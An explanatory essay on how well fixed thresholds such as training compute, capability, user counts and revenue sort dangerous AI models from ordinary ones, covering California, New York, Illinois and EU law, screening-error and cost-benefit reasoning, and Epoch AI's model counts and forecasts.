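# How well fixed thresholds sort dangerous AI systems from ordinary ones

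## Four kinds of threshold and the duties they trigger

A fixed threshold is a number in a rule, above which extra duties apply. Laws on artificial intelligence, online platforms, banks and mergers all use such numbers. Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must publish a report on the model before releasing it, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company that trains a model with slightly fewer operations has neither duty for that model, even if it behaves identically to one slightly above the threshold.

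California's legislators were worried about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, but a count of operations is only a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for those harms. A threshold based on a proxy can leave a dangerous system or firm below the line (a missed case) or put an ordinary one above it (a needless catch). How often each error happens depends on what the threshold counts. Rule-makers have mostly counted four things: the computation used to train an AI model, the abilities a model shows in tests, the size of an online audience, and the size of a firm or deal in money.

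### Training compute and capability

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training consists of showing the model data and nudging the parameters so that its predictions improve, which takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. For a language model, engineers often estimate it as

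training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training text)

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold and well under half of California's.

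A high-end AI chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below full speed.

Capability means what the finished model can do, such as find a flaw in software or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. It has no natural unit, so testers set tasks and judge the results, and a different set of tasks can give a different answer. Compute is a rough proxy for capability because larger models trained on more data usually predict better. Capability is in turn only a proxy for harm, since a capable model may hurt nobody if people use it carefully.

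### The compute thresholds in AI law

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since written the figure into law.

California's SB 53 sets two thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. Anyone who trains or begins to train such a model is a frontier developer. Before release, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. The developer must report a critical safety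 incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff for raising concerns about catastrophic risk.

The second step depends on revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if its group took more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It has to summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up with a 10^26 model and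 $400 million in revenue therefore has to report incidents, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under the act for failing to. The incident duty also depends on the model, so even a large developer need not report an incident with a model below the compute threshold, although the legislature "encouraged" developers to do so.

New York's law is now close to California's. The legislature's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days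 in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says uses the same core template. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits. Large developers must commission one every year from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version before signature, bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, and requires the developer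 to publish a summary of the findings. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 California's is the only one of the three in force.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Commission presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, equates these with capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue under the European Commission's *Article 52* that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The European threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the provider, whereas California's decides the matter on compute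 alone.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers above the European line to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Openly released models above the line also lose the exemptions that smaller open models have. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

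The Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* equates with a model of about a billion parameters. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and one of its criteria is reach, which is presumed to be wide once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The 2026 amendments kept the act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which appears in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. That article also empowers the Commission to change the threshold.

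### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Capability thresholds developed mainly in policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it could open new routes to severe harm. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability.

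Capability thresholds are described in words, with no agreed number. The company picks the tests, runs them, and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. The state laws give this private judgement some legal weight. In California, a large frontier developer must define its capability thresholds in a published framework, and it faces a penalty if it fails to comply with that framework. The compute and revenue figures determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but the state does not choose where those thresholds lie.

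### Audience, assets and deal size

Size thresholds have a longer record in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Britain's Online Safety Act uses both user numbers and features. Under 2025 regulations, a service enters Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million of them in the UK, or more than 7 million if it also lets them reshare posts. The categories add to duties that smaller services also have, such as dealing with illegal content.

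After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of American banks with $50 billion or more in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts the dollar threshold for mergers every year. In 2026 the parties to a deal worth more than $133.9 million generally have to notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, before closing, though deals up to about $535 million are exempt if the parties are small enough.

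| Rule | Measure and number | Who measures | Main extra duties | Force of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Provider, which notifies the Commission | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Presumption, open to rebuttal |
| California SB 53, first step | Over 10^26 operations | Developer | Transparency report, incident reports in 15 days | Conclusive |
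| California SB 53, second step | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | Developer | Published risk framework, risk summaries | Conclusive |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same two lines as California | Developer; large ones file a statement | Similar to California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Conclusive |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same two lines as California | Developer; large ones file a statement | Similar to New York, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Conclusive |
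| Company frameworks | Described capabilities, no common number | The company's testers, sometimes with outsiders | Safeguards before release or further development | The company's own judgement |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | Platform publishes its count | Yearly risk assessment, outside audit, data access for researchers | Binding once the Commission designates |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | 34 million UK users, or 7 million with resharing; both need a recommender | Ofcom, the regulator | Content controls for adult users, action on fraudulent adverts | Binding once Ofcom registers the service |
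| US bank supervision | $250 billion in assets; optional from $100 billion | Bank, in its regulatory filings | Stress tests, stricter capital and liquidity rules | Conclusive at the top, discretionary below |
| US merger notification | Deal value over $133.9 million in 2026 | The merging parties | Notify and wait | Conclusive for filing only |

The merger threshold in the last row differs in kind from the others. Crossing it requires the parties to file but does not indicate whether the deal harms competition, and the agencies can still challenge a deal below it.

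### Why lawmakers choose numbers

SB 53 shows fairly directly why legislators prefer a number to a regulator's judgement about which models are dangerous. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

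Compute does well on the first of these because a company reserves chips and money before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations it will perform. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the same reasoning for the EU's notification rule. Capability becomes clear much later, sometimes only after release. Calculating compute, by multiplying chips by hours or parameters by tokens, also costs almost nothing compared with a serious test of biological or hacking ability, which needs specialists.

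Training computation is harder for outsiders to verify than revenue or bank assets, which auditors check routinely. The developer holds the training logs, and California has no office that counts operations independently. The statute counts the original training run and later modifications, but it does not address abandoned experiments or the computation another model uses to produce training data.

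A numerical threshold at least narrows what a firm can dispute. When the retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act, the dispute was over how many of its 83 million users to count. The EU's General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025 without having to decide whether the company was dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. In the bill's findings, the Legislature said it aimed to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

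## Theory: the errors a threshold on a proxy makes

A fixed threshold works like a screening test in medicine. A doctor takes one cheap measurement and sorts patients into those who need a closer look and those who can go home, and some patients end up in the wrong group. Two fractions describe how well the sorting goes. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that the threshold catches, and precision is the share of caught systems that are dangerous:

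sensitivity = dangerous systems caught ÷ all dangerous systems

precision = dangerous systems caught ÷ all systems caught

In an invented example, companies release 200 AI models in a year, and 10 of them would cause a catastrophe without extra precautions. A compute threshold catches 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous 10. Its sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/30, about 27%. It misses two dangerous models and needlessly catches 22 others.

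The share of models sorted correctly is a nearly useless score when dangerous models are rare. This threshold sorts 176 of the 200 models correctly, or 88%. A law that covered no models would sort 190 correctly, or 95%, but would miss every dangerous one.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A regulator that examines the 30 caught models will gradually learn how many were harmless. Nobody examines the other 170, so each of the two missed cases stays unknown until it does damage.

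### Moving the number

Suppose the regulator in the example tries other numbers. These figures are invented too.

| Threshold | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Sensitivity | Precision | Dangerous share of the models this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Original | 30 | 8 | 80% | 27% | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Low | 60 | 9 | 90% | 15% | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
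| None (all models covered) | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 1 of 140 (0.7%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more ordinary ones. Raising it does the reverse. The threshold only decides where to cut the ranking of the 200 models by compute. To improve sensitivity and precision at once, the regulator needs a proxy that ranks the models better. If a good test of hacking and laboratory skills put 9 of the 10 dangerous models in its top 15, a threshold that flagged those 15 would have 90% sensitivity and 60% precision.

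### When a duty is worth its cost

Which row is best depends on the duty. Let p be the probability that a model will cause the harm if nobody imposes the duty, M the size of the harm, r the share of that harm the duty prevents, and C the cost of complying. Covering the model prevents p × r × M of harm on average, and it is worthwhile if that exceeds C. Dividing both sides by rM gives the condition

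p > C / (rM)

If a duty costs $2 million and prevents a tenth of a $1 billion harm, rM is $100 million and the break-even probability of harm is 2%. The duty should then apply to a model with a 3% chance of causing the harm but not to one with a 1% chance.

The condition applies to the next model the threshold would add, so the relevant figures are in the last column of the table. Going from 30 models to 60 is worthwhile because the added models have a 3.3% chance of danger, which is above 2%. Covering the remaining 140 is not, because their chance is only 0.7%. The low threshold is therefore the best of the four options for this duty, although 51 of the 60 models it catches are ordinary. If a duty imposes little burden, catching many ordinary models is weak evidence against a threshold.

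The cut-off depends on the duty. A short incident report might cost $50,000 and prevent 1% of the harm, which puts the cut-off at 0.5%, so every model in the example should carry that duty. Security and deployment controls might cost $150 million and prevent half the harm, which puts the cut-off at 30%. Only the top 10 models then qualify, which leaves out half of the dangerous ones. A light duty can therefore use a low threshold on a crude proxy, but a heavy duty needs a high threshold or a better proxy.

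The formula leaves some things out. C should include the regulator's time and whatever the public loses if a useful model arrives late. M varies between models, since a flaw in a model with a hundred million users can hurt more people. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same loss spread over many accidents would want a lower cut-off. The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate p for a real model with any confidence, which is why lawmakers use a proxy.

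### Compute as a first filter

For heavy duties, one option is to use two tests in sequence, as Heim and Koessler propose for AI in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is three steps away. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. If these correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

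They propose attaching duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse to cruder proxies. Crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, plus a few precautions that the company can drop if the tests find nothing. The choice of costly safeguards should then depend on the test results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes the same view and describes the threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny.

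With the invented numbers, adding the second test can produce a larger net gain than either threshold alone. Putting the $150 million duty on all 30 models above the original threshold costs $4.5 billion and prevents $4 billion of harm, a net loss of $500 million. Putting it on only the top 10 produces a net gain of $1 billion. If an evaluation costing $10 million per model identified the dangerous models perfectly, testing the 30 would cost $300 million and applying the duty to the eight dangerous ones would cost $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $2.5 billion. Testing all 200 would find the other two dangerous models, but the extra tests would cost so much that the net gain would fall to $1.5 billion.

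The argument depends heavily on how accurate the evaluation is, however. If it finds six of the eight dangerous models and wrongly flags four ordinary ones, the gain drops to $1.2 billion. If it finds only five, the gain is $850 million, and the regulator would have done better with a high compute threshold and no testing. Heim and Koessler are themselves fairly pessimistic about capability tests. They note that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, that small changes in wording can change the results, and that a company may pick favourable tests. These are good reasons not to use capability as the first filter, but they also weaken the second stage of their scheme.

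Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add a third stage. They place the three measures at successive distances from harm:

- Compute is furthest away and easy to measure, so it should select models for scrutiny.
- Capability is closer, so it should be the main trigger for safeguards.
- Estimated risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the ideal basis for decisions but still too unreliable to settle them.

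Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. The condition p > C/(rM) is a risk threshold of this kind. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use such limits mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. They warn that a risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of flights against which aviation regulators can check their estimates.

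Existing laws follow the filter idea unevenly. The EU's comes close, since a provider can rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk. California's threshold can't be rebutted, but it mostly triggers disclosure duties, which meets the cost condition. Oddly, California's heavier duties also depend on $500 million in revenue. Revenue shows who can afford compliance, and perhaps whose models have many users, but it is probably no better than compute as a sign of what a model can do.

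### Hooker's objection

The filter argument assumes that a given amount of compute goes with a fairly steady probability of danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputes this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any hard-coded threshold. A threshold set too low overwhelms regulators, while one set too high becomes "decorative". Hooker adds that none of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

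Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters.

Comparing Falcon with the small Llama shows that the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, which measured efficiency trends confirm. It is weaker evidence that compute ranks models badly at any one time, because the Llama model came out later and the two differed less in training compute than in parameters. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the usual estimate they took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a factor of five, compared with more than 20 in parameters, and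 both models fall below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds that trigger the heavier duties. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but the frontier models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice to a working pathogen, a model that reaches it two years later with a tenth of the compute is just as dangerous, and a fixed threshold misses it. Watching the largest models is enough if the danger lies mostly in being first, before anyone has prepared. Heim and Koessler allow for both, saying that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may adapt in the meantime. Adaptation seems plausible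 for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but less so for biological weapons, since vaccines and stockpiles take years.

Hooker also argues that much of a model's ability now comes after training or outside it. A model can reason at length before answering, pick the best of many attempts, search for documents or take in whole books. These methods add little or nothing to training compute, but one estimate puts their gains at 5 to 20 times the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection and adds distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one at much lower cost.

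Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should set the threshold by what finished products can do, and could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. A 20-fold gain would be twice that margin. Their better argument is that some of these methods help large models more than small ones, which keeps the ranking roughly intact as all the models improve. They also advise counting only the compute used in pre-training, the main run on bulk text, because later fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so counting cumulative compute, as the European and Californian laws do, now looks like the better choice.

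Both sides accept that nobody predicts abilities well. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to performance, forecast loss rather than specific skills, and Hooker notes that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Skills can appear abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until a jump at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that is often the right way to score a dangerous task.

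Hooker argues that this unpredictability undermines any choice of threshold, while Heim and Koessler see it as the reason to closely examine models larger than any before them. It is a strong objection to a law that uses compute to decide what a company may release, but a much weaker objection to one that uses compute to decide which models to test.

Hooker also objects on statistical grounds, saying that fixed thresholds suit quantities that follow a stable bell curve, such as babies' birth weights, and fail for skewed and shifting ones such as compute. But the shape of the curve seems not to matter. Drivers' blood alcohol, one of Hooker's own examples of a successful limit, doesn't follow a bell curve, since most drivers have none. The limit works because a given level of alcohol impairs people about as much this year as it did thirty years ago. Compute lacks that kind of stability, so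 the objection about shifting still holds.

Hooker gives a clear example of a threshold catching a model needlessly. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models. Heim and Koessler more or less concede this case, saying that the evidence for scaling laws in biology is too thin to be sure a compute threshold makes sense there.

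### Misdirected scrutiny

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, focuses more on how thresholds affect the work of safety teams. It compares compute to wattage, since you can't tell from wattage whether the current is going to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive carries different risks from a similar model that summarises hospital notes. Cohere argues that if the law concentrates on large models, safety teams will spend their time on speculative dangers and neglect bias, misinformation and toxic output. Cohere has a stake in the question because it sells AI models.

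Heim and Koessler have a fair answer to the wattage point. They say that most AI rules should not depend on compute, that discrimination in hiring belongs in rules about hiring, and that copyright and privacy rules should cover every general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act is built that way. The point about staff time is harder to dismiss. If a company has only so many safety specialists, C in the formula should be larger, because it should include the harm those people would otherwise have prevented. Cohere doesn't measure how much work has moved, so the size of the effect is unknown.

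The burden may also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) accepts compute as an initial filter but projects that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. If most of the added models are ordinary, a fixed threshold's precision will fall every year. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma, since cheaper and more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, to keep catching the same abilities, and also a reason to raise it, to spare smaller companies.

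*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that a threshold gives companies a reason to train with less compute, because costs jump once they cross it (economists call this a notch). Heim and Koessler reply that, with the same training methods, a company that cuts compute also gets a weaker and therefore safer model. That is true if the company simply trains less, but not if it spends the savings on better methods. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to improve their methods, though, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26-operation run cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips.

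### Why a crude rule can still be the better choice

Lawyers argued about crude numerical limits long before AI. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content when a court later applies it to what the driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but standards usually cost more to use, because each person must guess what the law requires and each judge must work it out again. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out how it applies to them.

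If the law instead imposed the $2 million duty on any of the 200 models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, each developer might spend $1.5 million on tests and lawyers to learn whether the duty applied, or $300 million in all. The original threshold costs perhaps $5 million to write into law and almost nothing to apply. Its mistakes cost another $240 million: $44 million for the 22 models it covers needlessly, and $98 million for each of the two dangerous models it misses, which is the harm the duty would have prevented minus the cost of the duty. The threshold is therefore cheaper overall, at about $245 million, even if every developer reads the standard perfectly and honestly.

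The standard would be cheaper than the rule if the advice cost $1 million per model. It would also be much cheaper than a rule with the high threshold, which misses five dangerous models, because that rule's mistakes cost $500 million. Kaplow's framework supports a crude threshold only where it is expensive to find out whether each model is dangerous and the threshold is set at roughly the right level.

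Kaplow also separates whether a law's content is set in advance from whether the law is simple or complicated, two questions that the AI debate tends to treat as one. A law can fix a long list of criteria in advance, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. The errors that concern Hooker come mostly from simplicity. Hooker proposes scrutinising roughly the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. This is more complicated but still a rule, so it keeps much of the certainty that rules offer. However, in the invented example it would select 10 to 20 models whether the year contained no dangerous ones or 40.

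Rewriting a $5 million rule every year would still cost far less than having 200 developers interpret a standard, so the critics' complaint that regulators would have to keep revising a fixed threshold looks less serious. The threshold does damage in the years when nobody revises it. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to check the executive order's threshold at least every couple of months. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, but in California only the Legislature can, whatever the yearly review finds.

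## Model data: what compute thresholds catch, and how that changes over time

Most AI companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate which models lie above a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group with a database of more than 3,700 models, listed 33 in mid-2025 that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Two of them, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also appeared to be above 10^26. Epoch believed another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it.

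### How Epoch makes its estimates

Epoch looked for candidates among recent releases from companies with enough chips for a large run, at the top of benchmark leaderboards, and among the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It calculated the compute directly where a company had disclosed enough. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, including Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is a guess based on earlier Claude models, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Only one model on the list is therefore clearly above California's threshold.

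For many of the others, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models with known compute, and read off the compute that would match each remaining model's scores. To check the method, Epoch withheld the known compute of several models and estimated it the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

An error of that size matters most near the threshold. Five of the test estimates were for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and two of those estimates were above it. Based on their scores, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when it had taken 7.9 × 10^24, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 2 × 10^25 when it had taken 6.3 × 10^24. The test included only one model above the threshold, and both estimates for it were also above. These are too few cases to prove a bias,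 but they suggest that some models on the list don't belong there.

Estimating compute from scores also assumes that companies get roughly the same ability out of each operation. Epoch partly allowed for progress by comparing only with models at least as efficient as Llama 3. Even so, a company with much better methods than its rivals will appear to have used more compute than it did. Because Epoch derived these compute estimates from ability, they can't be used as evidence that compute tracks ability.

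The list gives a rough idea of precision. It includes GPT-4, which people have used widely since March 2023 without causing a catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes, and many of the other models have similar abilities. It also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which can produce convincing fakes but are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. If danger means mass casualties, most of the 33 models appear to be false positives. If it also covers lesser harms that spread through wide use, as the EU's definition of systemic risk does, fewer of them are.

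### Forecasts of the count

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in April 2025 how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds would grow. They first projected that the total compute AI companies use would rise 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast based on chip production, which they trusted more, and the 6.3-fold growth in past data on training compute. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

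They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They calculated how many models each share could train, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest run.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
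|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's count of models above the lower threshold, 10^25, rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025, roughly as forecast. That pace would give about 42 by the end of the year. Growth above the higher threshold, 10^26, looked slower. Epoch AI had counted two such models by mid-2025, and Grok 4, released that July, makes three. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known. Three models is the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of 2025, though half the year remained.

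Kumar and Manning also applied their model to past years, and the true counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside its 90% intervals. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published the following month, forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central forecast passes 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are fairly close for the end of 2026, at 24 and 30 models, but they use the same database, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

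Both forecasts also leave models out. The database covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record, cost over $1 million to train, or attract many citations or users. When Epoch made its forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the frontier moves past a fixed threshold, the forecasts will miss more of the models above it. They also don't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately, although a law might treat them as new models. The burden on a regulator could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

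### Why the number drifts in two directions

The growth comes mainly from larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest runs grows about fivefold a year (range four to six). Most of this increase comes from higher spending. In Epoch's central forecast scenario, spending on the largest run triples every year, and better chips and longer runs bring the growth in compute to 4.6-fold. The best-documented models fit the trend. By Epoch's figures, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and training Grok 3, released 23 months later, took 22 times as much, or almost exactly fivefold growth a year.

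Meanwhile, developers need less compute for any given result. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024, from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold saving each year. The time for a tenfold saving is then

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Plausible halving times range from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. If that compute falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold.

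Together, the two trends change what a fixed threshold catches, an effect called threshold drift. The table shows this for a dangerous ability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today and a typical model from a smaller developer that takes 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, while compute budgets grow fivefold.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the dangerous ability | Compute of the smaller developer's latest model |
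|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Under a 10^26 threshold, the law covers the first but not the second today, and their positions switch after about a year and a half.

Covering the smaller developer may not be a mistake. After two years it has 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and methods nine times as efficient as today's, which is worth about 2.3 × 10^27 of today's operations. Its model should therefore have the dangerous ability too, and the law's only error is to miss the models below 10^26 FLOP that also have it. If society has adapted in the meantime, as Heim and Koessler allow, those models no longer matter and the law covers the smaller developer's model needlessly.

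Kumar and Manning also forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. In their view, whether this is better than a fixed threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute or from the distance to the frontier.

Methods may now be improving faster than threefold a year. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, shows that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

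That figure doesn't convert directly into an efficiency rate, because larger runs also reduce log-perplexity. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so some of the improvement may be specific to code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write programs. If methods did improve ninefold a year, a tenfold reduction in compute would take just over a year.

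### How much compute the leading models of 2026 took

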